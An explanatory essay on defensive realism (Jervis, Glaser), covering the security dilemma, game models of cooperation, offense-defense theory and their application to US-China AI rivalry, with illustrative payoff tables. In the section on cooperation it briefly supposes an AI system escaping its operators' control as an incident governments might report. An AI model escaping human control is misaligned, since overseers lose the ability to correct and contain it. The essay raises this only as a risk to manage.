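# Defensive realist conditions for cooperation between rival AI powers

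## The security dilemma and the AI competition

Defensive realists, a school of thought in international relations, argue that although states distrust one another and have no government above them, a state that wants only to be safe may do better by holding back than by competing. Two American political scientists, Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser, developed much of the reasoning about when restraint is the better choice, with armies, navies and nuclear missiles in mind. Scholars have since applied that reasoning to artificial intelligence, where the United States and China each treat the other's progress as a danger. For example, Kot (2025) uses it in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* to explain why Washington restricts technology exports to China.

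### Anarchy and the security dilemma

In this literature, anarchy means not chaos but the absence of any authority above states that could enforce agreements or protect them. A citizen can go to court over a broken contract or call the police about a burglar, but a state can do neither. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that, under anarchy, a policy that would benefit everyone if all states followed it may bring disaster on a state that follows it alone. States can therefore end up worse off than they need to be even when all of them would gladly keep the status quo. Promises offer limited reassurance because today's leaders cannot bind their successors.

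The security dilemma is the situation in which steps a state takes for its own security make other states less secure. Suppose an island state that imports its food builds a navy to protect its shipping lanes, with no intention of attacking anyone. A trading state across the water, also content with what it has, sees a fleet that could blockade its ports. It cannot know the islanders' intentions, so it builds warships too. The islanders know they meant no harm, but they now see a foreign fleet that could starve them, so they build more ships. Both states end up paying for an arms race, although each wanted only to be safe.

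In Jervis's historical case, Britain needed a large navy before the First World War to protect its shipping, but that navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany began building a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis judges this view half correct. Germany did intend its navy as a weapon against Britain, but the British tended to forget how vulnerable Germany already was to them.

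The idea is older than Jervis's article. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, credits the political scientist John Herz with identifying the concept in 1950 and points to a 1951 book by the historian Herbert Butterfield. Jervis showed that the dilemma's severity varies even under constant anarchy, depending on whether attack or defense has the advantage and whether an observer can tell the two apart.

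Glaser also found a gap in the original argument. Jervis had explained the loss of security by saying that when a state arms, its rival arms in return and erases the gain. That explains why the state is less safe than it was just after its own buildup, but not why it should be less safe than before anyone armed, since two equal buildups might cancel out and leave both sides poorer. Part of the missing explanation is political. The rival may conclude from the buildup that the state has hostile motives, and it will then be harder to coexist with.

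### Frightened rivals and aggressive ones

The island story depends on both states being security seekers, which want only to be safe and would not expand if they felt safe. A security seeker may still expand out of fear. Jervis partly explains Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War in this way, because no international authority could guarantee Japan the supplies it would need in wartime. A greedy state wants to expand for reasons other than security, though it may well be frightened too. Glaser prefers "greedy" to the more common "aggressive" or "expansionist" because those words blur the two motives.

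These two kinds of rival correspond to two models of conflict, which lead to opposite advice. In the spiral model, the rival is a security seeker, and threats confirm its fears and lead it to arm further. In the deterrence model, the rival is greedy, so it reads concessions as weakness and asks for more. A government that picks the wrong model makes its position worse. The evidence for choosing between them is often poor, since both kinds of rival build weapons and insist that the weapons are for defense.

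Jervis traces many spirals to a failure of empathy. Leaders assume that the other side knows their arms are defensive, so they take its objections as proof of guilt. At the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson applied this reasoning to any country that felt the treaty was directed against it, quoting the Bible on the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. Glaser stresses that a spiral can occur without this mistake if the rival thinks the state *might* already have felt secure. New weapons are then harder to explain by fear, so even a rational rival will raise its estimate of the state's greed. Glaser also disputes the common claim that uncertain states must assume the worst. Uncertainty alone gives no reason to change an estimate, and assuming the worst can lead to needlessly provocative policies.

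Sensitivity to spirals can also be dangerous. In the 1930s, British leaders' views about the causes of the First World War inclined them to see Hitler as having limited and legitimate grievances. As Jervis observes, their policy was well designed for a Germany that accepted the status quo, but Hitler's Germany did not.

Realists disagree about what a state should do when it cannot be sure which kind of rival it faces. Offensive realism, whose best-known advocate is John Mearsheimer, is the view that anarchy and uncertainty about intentions push great powers to seek as much power as they can. Even a state that cares only about survival should therefore want hegemony, and because technology adds to both wealth and military strength, it should want as large a technological lead as it can get. Defensive realism is the view that anarchy does not always reward competition. A state seeking security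 may do best by restraint, because grabbing every advantage may frighten others into arming or allying against it. Glaser's version of defensive realism explains when competition is safer and when restraint is.

Kot sides with the defensive realists on AI, arguing that offensive realism neglects how China and the United States react to each other. China pursues technological strength partly because it is deeply suspicious of American intentions, and American policy responds to China's rising capabilities. This is a fair criticism of how offensive realism explains the race, but it does not establish that either government is a security seeker.

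### Two games

Jervis used two simple games to make the problem precise, and they recur in much of the later debate about AI. In each game, two players choose either to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). In arms control, cooperating means showing restraint and defecting means arming. Two letters describe each outcome, with a state's own move first, so CD means that the state showed restraint while its rival armed.

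The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap a stag. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit, which he likes less than stag, and the others get nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and each suspect gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. The ranks below run from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

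| Outcome | Meaning in an arms competition | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | Both hold back | 1 | 2 |
| DC | One arms while the rival holds back | 2 | 1 |
| DD | Both arm | 3 | 3 |
| CD | One holds back while the rival arms | 4 | 4 |

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in the order of a player's top two outcomes, but the effect is large. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, defection is the better move whatever the rival does, so two rational players end at mutual defection (DD) although both prefer mutual cooperation (CC). In a stag hunt, a player who expects cooperation wants to cooperate. But a hunter may doubt that his companion understands the plan or can resist chasing a passing rabbit, and if he voices the doubt, he gives the companion a reason to defect first. Jervis adds that when players expect to repeat a prisoner's dilemma indefinitely,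 it comes to resemble the stag hunt, because each would give up the power to defect if the others did too.

Officials have reasoned in these terms without using the vocabulary. Jervis reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both built. He concluded that Britain should build, but he never considered the case in which neither did (CC).

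A state's ranking of outcomes can also depend on its opponent. According to Glaser, a security seeker has stag hunt preferences when it faces another security seeker. When it faces a greedy state, taking territory becomes useful as a means to safety, so it has prisoner's dilemma preferences instead. Some game theorists have objected that payoffs should not change with the type of opponent, and Glaser concedes that a better treatment would need a game of several rounds.

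### The United States and China in late 2026

The rival AI powers are the United States and China, where companies do most of the AI development. The leading developers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of strong Chinese contenders against three American champions. Some critics think it is misleading to speak of a race between states because researchers and ideas have crossed borders so freely. Kot replies that governments shape those flows and can cut them off.

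The most visible contest is over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The United States has a small lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on December 3, 2026, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models. In September, Western experts generally put the American lead at around six months, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026).

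A single number for the gap hides differences between skills, some of which matter more to security than others. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that test AI models, examined the earlier Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the strongest models in hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 flaws in browser software, the strongest models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

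Chips are the clearest American advantage. Training advanced models takes enormous computing power, and on October 7, 2022, Washington sharply restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. American officials said they were targeting the Chinese military, which had used supercomputers to help design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. One analyst quoted by Kot saw the restrictions as an open attempt to stop China from becoming an advanced economic peer. The episode closely fits the security dilemma, because observers in the targeted country have good reason to see a measure that the other government describes as protection as an attack on their country's future.

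Military use is harder to measure. The Pentagon wants AI to combine data from the sensors of every service, identify targets and recommend which weapons to use against them. Yet the defense analyst Paul Scharre, whose work Kot discusses, finds that military spending on AI is far below the level seen in a true arms race, such as the Anglo-German naval race. Scharre accepts that countries may be racing to adopt AI across their economies. Such a race would still have military consequences, because a country with a stronger economy can later spend more on its military.

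The two countries also compete for AI talent, where the American position has weakened. The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to figures in The Next Web (2026).

Chinese and American officials each describe the other country's AI as a threat. ABC News reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) that in September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of systems that make it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons. Washington accuses Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. Both a security seeker and a greedy state looking for a pretext would voice such fears.

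### What cooperation could mean

Some forms of cooperation between the two governments would be much more demanding than others. The least demanding is to warn each other of incidents. For example, one government might tell the other that an AI system has escaped its operators' control, or that an intrusion into a foreign network was an accident. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that direct communication and decision times measured in hours helped keep Cold War proxy conflicts from becoming wars between the superpowers, and they expect AI to shorten those times. The two governments could also exchange methods for testing models, which would reveal somewhat more about their own systems.

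The two states might go further and limit particular uses of AI, for example by agreeing to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands or to keep AI agents out of each other's power grids. Each would give up an option that its generals may value, and would struggle to tell from outside whether the other had done the same.

The most demanding form of cooperation is a verified limit on development itself, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model, checked by inspectors. A cheated state could lose most under this kind of limit, because its rival's AI would keep improving while its own did not. Much of the public discussion when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026 was about something close to this. Volz and Metz described intense interest in an agreement on the pace of AI development, and low expectations of getting a serious one.

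Forms of cooperation can build on one another. Jervis recommends breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can see at each step whether the other has kept its word, and loses little if it has not. Inspection also helps, because it can warn that a peaceful rival is changing, though it cannot guarantee that the rival will stay peaceful. Two governments unwilling to rely on a training ceiling for their safety could start by reporting incidents and see how honest the reports are.

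## Jervis's conditions for cooperation between rivals

How far a government can rely on a rival's promise depends partly on what the government would lose if the rival broke it. Jervis starts from that loss, using the four outcomes of the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma to ask what makes two wary states more likely to reach mutual restraint (CC). He then asks how weapons and geography affect whether a state can protect itself without endangering its neighbors.

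### What each outcome is worth

Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited, by cooperating while the other side defects (CD), drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A hunter who will starve if he misses today's meal may leave the stag hunt to chase a rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. Most states have more to fall back on. As Adam Smith told a worried friend, there is "a great deal of ruin in a nation". A state that can survive a broken agreement or a surprise attack has time to find out what its rival is doing.

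After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor on the Continent had made its intentions plain, because it was an island with a stable political system. Austria had strong powers around it and feared that foreign revolutions would spread to its own people, so it would already be in grave danger by the time an aggressor had shown itself. This weakness made Austria a threat to others, because it led Metternich, Austria's leading statesman, to claim a right to supervise the governments of smaller states. British leaders rejected that claim.

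Officials in the same government can disagree about how large the loss would be. When Americans debated a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

Cooperation also becomes more likely as the gain from exploiting a rival (DC) falls. Extra weapons are worth little to a state that cannot use them to gain territory or influence, and conquered territory may be expensive to garrison and hard to absorb. Exploitation can also hurt a state later. After 1871 Bismarck wanted the other powers to help him preserve the status quo, but they distrusted him because of his earlier wars.

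The remaining two payoffs are those of mutual restraint (CC) and mutual arming (DD). Cooperation is more likely when both sides gain more from restraint and when arming, with its risk of war, would harm them more. Jervis doubts that trade alone can make restraint valuable enough, since the United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the Second World War. If a breakdown would be very harmful, however, the rivals may end up in a game of Chicken. In Chicken, each side would like to exploit the other but would rather give in than face a breakdown, so each tries to convince the other that it will stand firm. Charles de Gaulle used this tactic when he threatened to break up the Common Market unless his partners met his wishes.

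Conditions for cooperation are best when a state would lose little if its rival cheated but a great deal if cooperation collapsed for good. A state that is safe only because it is much stronger than everyone else does not meet the second condition, because it could withstand a collapse. Its rivals therefore have little leverage over it and good reason to arm.

Finally, each state has to judge how likely the other is to cooperate, and it can raise that likelihood by making the other feel safer. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both superpowers would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. Washington would lose some of its power to coerce Moscow, but Moscow could be calmer.

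### How much trust is enough

A state has to compare what it can expect from cooperating with what it can expect from defecting. Jervis describes this comparison in words, and a little algebra makes it exact. Let p be the probability, in the state's own estimate, that its rival will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth p × CC + (1 − p) × CD on average, and defecting is worth p × DC + (1 − p) × DD. Cooperating is at least as good when

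p × (CC − DC) ≥ (1 − p) × (DD − CD)

The left side is what the state would throw away by arming against a rival that was holding back. The right side is what it would lose by holding back against a rival that was arming. Each is weighted by its probability. Solving for p gives the least confidence that makes cooperation worthwhile:

p ≥ (DD − CD) / ((DD − CD) + (CC − DC))

This threshold exists only if CC is worth more than DC, as in the stag hunt. The payoffs below are illustrative and do not measure any real competition.

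| Situation | CC | DC | DD | CD | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Being exploited hurts less | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.75 | 20% |
| Being exploited hurts more | 4 | 3 | 2 | −2 | 80% |
| Exploiting the rival pays more | 4 | 3.75 | 2 | 1 | 80% |
| Mutual restraint pays more | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 20% |
| Mutual arming costs more | 4 | 3 | 1.25 | 1 | 20% |

With the starting payoffs, the state loses one point if it wrongly arms and one point if it wrongly trusts, so it needs at least a 50% chance that the rival will cooperate. If being exploited is only slightly worse than mutual arming (CD = 1.75), a 20% chance is enough. If being exploited would be disastrous (CD = −2), the state needs an 80% chance. The rival's behavior and the value of cooperation are the same in all three cases.

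The prisoner's dilemma swaps the top two payoffs, so that DC = 4 and CC = 3, and leaves the others at 2 and 1. If the game is played once, cooperating is worth 1 + 2p and defecting is worth 2 + 2p, so defecting is one point better whatever p is. Even a state certain of its rival's restraint would therefore arm, and only the prospect of further rounds can change that.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, derive the same threshold in a model where each state is either a normal type with stag hunt preferences or a bad type that always arms. They show that peace requires each state to have enough trust in the other. If everyone knows that the first state is normal but it has too little trust in the second, it will arm. The second will foresee this and arm too, even if it is also normal. High trust on both sides makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee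 it, because when the two states choose at the same time, each will still arm if it expects the other to.

Cooperation also depends on the order of moves. Jervis argued that a state with little to lose from being exploited can wait to see what its rival does. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that moving in turn usually helps peace, provided that the second state can see the first state's move clearly. With the starting payoffs above, a state that moves first needs only 33% confidence that its rival will return its restraint, because if it armed, its rival would certainly arm too. If the rival mistakes restraint for arming one time in ten, and arms in response, the required confidence rises to 37%. At one time in three, it reaches 50%, the same as when both states move at once.

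### Whether attack or defense has the advantage

Better payoffs make cooperation easier, but they do not explain why making one state safer should make another less safe. Jervis adds two variables to explain this. The first is the offense-defense balance, which compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to defend successfully. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own.

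The balance involves two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose 50 cents is enough. If one side spends an extra $100 million, the other can restore its security with $50 million, the first side can answer that with $25 million, and the increases shrink until the race ends. If the offset costs two dollars, each response is larger than the last.

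The second question is whether it is better, with existing forces, to strike first or to wait. This matters most in a crisis. If striking first is likely to bring victory, a state seeking security may attack because it expects to be attacked. Jervis compares this situation to that of a police officer in a dark alley facing a suspect who seems to be holding a weapon.

A strong offense raises the threshold because it makes being exploited more dangerous and exploiting others more rewarding. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, go further and model states that are in a prisoner's dilemma if offense has the advantage and a stag hunt if defense does. Each state gets a slightly unreliable reading of the balance. A state whose reading clearly favors offense will arm. A state whose reading is somewhat more favorable to defense fears that its rival got the worse one,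 so it arms too. The same fear leads states with still more favorable readings to arm, until even a state certain that it is in a stag hunt does so. In their simplest examples, this happens whenever the threshold is above 50%, and talks between the two sides often fail to prevent it. Acharya and Ramsay use this chain of reasoning to represent deep suspicion about what a rival believes, and they do not suppose that leaders actually work through so many steps.

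Geography and technology are the main influences on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Oceans, wide rivers and mountains help defenders, who can gather all their troops at the barrier while the attackers cross a few at a time. British officials valued Afghanistan as a buffer because it had few roads and no railways for Russia's larger army to use. Russia built its own railways with a wider gauge than its neighbors, which complicated supply for any army crossing the border, including Russia's.

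A treaty can sometimes make attack harder, as a mountain range does. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands apart from Hawaii. The Japanese fleet was too small to beat the American fleet far from Japan, and the American fleet lacked the protected bases it would need to attack Japan. The agreement left the Philippines exposed, but it made both homelands safer than an arms race would have.

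Technology shifts the balance less predictably. Europe's medieval fortresses held off attackers until firearms spread at the end of the fifteenth century, and defenders recovered much of the lost ground after about 1660. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, early analyses suggested that $20,000 missiles could stop tanks costing half a million dollars each, but later work left Jervis unable to say which side had the advantage. Critics doubt that anyone can measure the balance at all, as Lynn-Jones (2001) reports in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*

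### The example of 1914

Leaders act on the offense-defense balance they perceive, which may not be the real one. Bismarck's wars had been quick, fairly cheap and decisive, and before 1914 most European leaders expected the next war to be similar. Jervis argues that this belief led states to look for permanent allies, because there would be no time to find them once fighting began. It also made them react sharply to each other's military budgets and feel strong pressure to move first in the final crisis. Once the war began, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. If governments had known this beforehand, their armies would have hurried to their own trenches, threatening nobody. The navies did behave this way in 1914, because everyone understood that mines, submarines and coastal forts protected a fleet in its bases.

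Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, collects statements by German, French, British and Russian leaders who believed in attacking. The French commander Ferdinand Foch argued that better firearms helped the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and each man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders, but if each man fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. The ratio is still two to one, and Foch's argument leaves out the cover that defenders usually shoot from behind.

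Some later historians reject this picture. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the Continent, knowing that it would probably be long and bloody, and not because they feared their enemies would attack first. If so, Germany was a greedy state, and knowing more about trench warfare might not have stopped it. Stein (2021), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, finds more disagreement among German commanders. Alfred von Schlieffen thought France would fall within weeks, while his successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, came to expect a long war. But both thought Germany needed a powerful opening offensive, because it faced enemies on two fronts and feared a war of attrition. This fits Lieber's view of what many leaders expected and Van Evera's view of what they planned, since a government may attack either because it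 thinks attacking is easy or because it thinks waiting is worse.

1914 is also a weak test of the theory because the theory drew heavily on it. Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, warn against testing a theory on a case that helped form it. The years after the war offer a partial check. Britain and France expected defense to dominate again, and Jervis argues that this let them adopt a relaxed posture that posed little danger to Germany. A contented Germany could have felt safe too, but Hitler's Germany looked for ways around the stalemate and found them in fast armored warfare.

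Nuclear weapons produced a different kind of stalemate, in which neither superpower could protect its cities, but neither could gain by attacking if the victim could still destroy it in return. Jervis regards this ability to retaliate, called second-strike capability, as equivalent to a strong defense. Both sides could have it at once, neither had to match every new missile, and in the 1970s deterring a direct attack on the United States cost less than 1% of its national product. Protecting distant allies was harder, since a threat to use nuclear weapons on an ally's behalf also endangered the other side.

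### Whether anyone can tell attack from defense

The other variable is offense-defense distinguishability, which is whether the forces and policies that protect a state look different from those it would need to attack. Fixed fortifications are the clearest case, because they can shelter an army but cannot occupy a neighbor's land. Jervis thinks a strong defense only eases the security dilemma, whereas a clear difference between defensive and offensive postures comes close to abolishing it. If defense is also at least as strong as offense, three benefits follow.

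The most direct of Jervis's conditions for cooperation is that a state can protect itself without threatening anyone. For example, a line of forts with a small army behind it makes its owner safer without making the neighbors less safe.

Other states can also infer a government's intentions from the weapons it buys. Security seekers can recognize one another this way, and an aggressor usually has to acquire offensive weapons before it can attack, which takes time and gives warning. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that no combination of powers could successfully attack Germany any longer, and asked what the additional weapons were for. Such inferences can be wrong, since a frightened state may buy more than its rivals think it needs.

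Arms agreements also become easier, since security seekers can ban the weapons most useful for attack. Franklin Roosevelt proposed this to the Geneva disarmament conference in 1933. Few such treaties exist, perhaps because governments do not always want their rivals to be safe or cannot agree on which weapons to ban.

The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, answered that some cases could be clear even if nobody could draw a fine line between the two. Jervis mostly sides with Simon, and asks whether a weapon is *more* useful for attack or for defense. By that test, the heavy tank was an offensive weapon in 1940. France could have used tanks to stop the German advance, but would not have needed them if Germany had none. Germany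 needed tanks to break through the French lines whether or not France had any.

Whether a weapon serves offense or defense can depend on context. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without antiaircraft missiles, which look purely defensive. Hitler built forts in the west partly to keep France from interfering elsewhere. A state that seeks security may also need offensive forces, for example to retake lost territory or keep a promise to an ally.

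Nuclear weapons reverse the usual labels of offense and defense. A state that could shield its cities from retaliation would be free to attack, so city defenses count as offensive. Land-based missiles are ambiguous because they can retaliate against cities or strike the other side's missiles first. The submarine missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were of little use for finding other submarines. A government could therefore show restraint by building missile submarines and giving up the means to hunt the other side's. Jervis concedes that this no longer works if leaders believe limited nuclear war is possible, since the missiles that deter a limited strike could also be used to start one.

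### Four possible worlds

Together, the two variables give four combinations, which Jervis calls worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defense look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but both sides may be safe enough |
| **Attack and defense look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

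In the doubly dangerous world, a state seeking security has almost no good choices. It buys the same weapons as an aggressor, and in a crisis it has the same reason to strike first. Its best hope is to change the conditions, as the superpowers did when they recognized that their vulnerable bombers and missiles were tempting targets and replaced them with better protected ones.

If attack and defense look alike but defense is stronger, a security seeker can react slowly to a rival's buildup and keep fewer arms than the rival, which shows that it is not about to attack. It can learn a little from how much the rival spends, though heavy spending may be a sign of fear. Jervis thinks most of history looked like this.

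If offensive and defensive postures look different but offense is stronger, a security-seeking state should buy defensive forces for as long as it can afford them and watch other states for the first sign of offensive ones. This can work if offense has only a modest advantage, but when the advantage is large, defense costs too much and even a peaceful state may attack rather than risk defeat. A nuclear example would be both sides relying on submarines that had become easy to find.

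In the doubly stable world, a security seeker can defend itself without threatening anyone, and a rival that starts to buy offensive weapons reveals its intentions while there is still time to respond. Jervis argues that Europe would have been in this world in the first decade of the twentieth century if its leaders had understood their own technology. That is hard to reconcile with his remark that, for most of the period between 1871 and 1914, nobody could have distinguished offensive from defensive forces in Europe. Trenches and machine guns made defense stronger, but they did not make a defensive army look different from an attacking one. If leaders had understood these weapons better, Europe might only have moved into the world where a state can safely be patient but still cannot infer its rival's intentions from its weapons.

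## Glaser's theory of when restraint is the safer choice

Jervis showed how weapons and geography can make restraint safer or more dangerous. In "Realists as Optimists: Cooperation as Self-Help" (Winter 1994–95), Glaser challenged the view, which many realists still held, that anarchy normally leads to competition. Glaser (2010), in *Rational Theory of International Politics*, extended the argument into a general theory of what a state should do, given its goals and constraints. Copeland (2011) calls the earlier version contingent realism, a fitting name because in Glaser's view whether a state should compete or cooperate depends on its situation.

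### Why self-help need not mean competition

Glaser begins from the premise, accepted by all realists, that a state has to provide for its own security because there is no authority above it. Realists call this condition self-help. A state can help itself without competing. If limiting its forces makes it safer, it is helping itself as much as a state that builds more. In *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, Glaser (2003) argues that a rational state should consider every available means, including arms races, restraint and international institutions.

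The next premise is that arming can make a state less safe. It can set off the kind of spiral Jervis described, and the state may also lose the arms race if its rival is richer or better at making the weapons. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argues that a more frightened rival is more dangerous because it is less willing to compromise, takes a harder line in crises, and has more reason to start a preventive war, meaning an attack launched now for fear of being weaker later.

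Around 1970, the United States was fitting its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. According to a history that Glaser cites, American advocates of the program exaggerated Soviet progress on the same technology. The Soviet Union saw the new American missiles as a growing threat.

Restraint has dangers too, since a rival may cheat on an agreement or see restraint as weakness. A security seeker therefore has to compare the risks of competing and cooperating. If competing is riskier, it should cooperate out of self-interest, even with a rival it distrusts.

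Offensive realists such as Mearsheimer give two reasons to expect competition to be the safer choice. One is the risk of cheating, which is especially dangerous in military matters because a state that discovers it too late may lose a war. Defensive realists can answer that a state in an arms race can also fall behind without noticing, and has no inspectors to warn it. The harm a cheater can do depends on how much it can build before it is caught, and on whether the extra weapons would be enough for a successful attack.

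The other reason is relative gains. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) argues that states also worry that a partner will gain more than they do from a bargain that both sides keep, and will use the difference against them later. This worry makes more sense for wealth or technology, which a state can turn into military power, than for security itself, because a security seeker that becomes safer loses nothing if its rival becomes even safer. Even a gap in wealth matters only if the richer state could gain from attacking, which is less likely when defense is strong or war would be very destructive.

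The Cold War offers some evidence on both worries. CNA's *Great Power Cooperation and Nuclear Risk Management* examines President Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal for mutual aerial inspection, the pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, and a mid-1960s understanding between Washington and Moscow about sharing nuclear weapons within NATO. It concludes that such cooperation is more likely to develop and last when leaders do not think relative material gains are at stake, when they take a long view, and when cheating is hard to hide. The obstacles Mearsheimer and Grieco identified were therefore real, but larger in some negotiations than in others. Three cases from a single rivalry are too few to show how often states overcome them.

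### Motives, material situation and information

In Glaser's theory, a state's best strategy depends on its motives, its material situation, and its information, above all what it knows about its rival's motives.

A security seeker has reason to arm only if arming makes it safer. A greedy state also considers what it could gain by expanding, so it may compete when a security seeker would hold back. But a greedy state that expects to fail may also hold back, preferring to keep what it has.

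Glaser argues that the spiral and deterrence models both overlook the insecure greedy state, which wants more than it has and also fears losing what it already has. Reassuring such a state, as the spiral model implies others should, addresses only its insecurity, while threatening it, as the deterrence model implies, addresses only its greed. The safest policy is usually to have forces that can defeat its attacks but cannot attack it. There are exceptions. For example, a government that wants to force a rival to change course might deliberately threaten it and then offer to remove the threat in return for concessions.

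The political scientist Randall Schweller has questioned whether the security dilemma explains anything. In his view, states that want only security have nothing to fear from one another, and if one of them is greedy, the others are arming against a real danger, so there is no dilemma. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* disagrees. Defensive realists answer that security seekers, like the two naval powers in the earlier example, do not know that the others are security seekers too. Glaser calls this uncertainty an essential part of the dilemma.

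Schweller's argument still has force in two respects. The security dilemma depends on a believable chance that a greedy state exists, because security seekers would not fear one another if greed were unheard of. And if a rival is plainly greedy and already feels secure, restraint has no fear to relieve.

A state's material situation consists of its power and Jervis's two variables. Power here means the state's resources compared with its rival's, and it largely determines who would win an arms race. Jervis's variables determine how much safety the state can get from those resources, and whether it can do so without also acquiring the means to attack. If defense has a large advantage, even a state with half its rival's wealth may be able to protect itself.

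A large lead in power can by itself discourage rivals from competing. After the Cold War, many realists expected other major powers to ally against the United States, which was far stronger than any of them. William Wohlforth argued that they did not try because they could not succeed. The American lead was too large, the United States was an ocean away, and any state that armed heavily enough to challenge it would have alarmed its own neighbors first.

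Glaser accepts much of this but doubts that power is the whole explanation, since a more united Europe would have had the resources to become a second superpower. Europeans saw no need to, because they were confident that the United States did not want to control them. If they had thought otherwise, its lead would probably not have stopped them from arming against it.

Information about a state's motives can matter as much as its weapons do. According to an article from George Washington University, the United States worries much more about a possible Iranian bomb than about Britain's long-established arsenal because it is confident that Britain seeks only security. Disagreement about Soviet motives also explains much of the American debate during the Cold War. Hawks thought the Soviet Union was bent on changing the status quo and wanted more military power to deter it. Doves thought it was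 mostly reacting to American threats and favored cooperative policies.

Glaser argues that realists cannot explain the security dilemma without considering states' beliefs about each other's motives. He is answering some realists who object that a theory built on power has no room for such beliefs. What a state knows about its rival at the outset, and what it learns as the two react to each other, affects how severe the dilemma is.

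In 2003 Glaser wrote that offensive realists wanted American policy to slow China's economic growth and prolong its military inferiority, while defensive realists wanted the United States to limit its missile defenses and be cautious about combining American and Japanese high technology. He thought China was probably the major power least sure of American goals. China was building up its own forces because it lacked a good ally against the United States, much as his theory would predict.

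Glaser (2024) returned to the question of motives in *Fear Factor*. If China and Russia are greedy, the standard advice is for the United States to strengthen its military advantages, make its resolve clear and try to weaken both countries. If they are insecure, American policymakers also have to consider how these measures look to China and Russia.

### A worked example

The safer choice can depend on the rival's motives. Suppose a security seeker is deciding whether to build missiles that could destroy its rival's missiles, and cares only about its risk of losing a major war in the next ten years. If the rival is also a security seeker, that risk is 1% with restraint but 6% with the new missiles, because they frighten the rival. If the rival is greedy, the risk is 30% with restraint and 15% with the missiles. These figures are invented, like those in the earlier table of payoffs, but the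 uncertainty is now about the rival's motives rather than its next move.

Suppose the state puts the chance that its rival is greedy at 40%. The average risk from arming is then 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 15% = 9.6%. The average risk from restraint is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 30% = 12.6%, so the state should arm. Then good intelligence lowers its estimate from 40% to 20%. Arming now carries a risk of 7.8% and restraint a risk of 6.8%, so the state should hold back, although neither state's weapons or wealth have changed. Restraint is the safer choice whenever the estimate is below 25%.

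A change in the state's material situation can have the same effect. Each of the last three rows below differs from the first in one way.

| Situation | Chance that the rival is greedy | Risk if the state arms | Risk if it holds back | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 9.6% | 12.6% | Arming |
| Better information about the rival | 20% | 7.8% | 6.8% | Restraint |
| Stronger defense | 40% | 9.6% | 7.8% | Restraint |
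| A rival that can build faster | 40% | 13.6% | 12.6% | Restraint |

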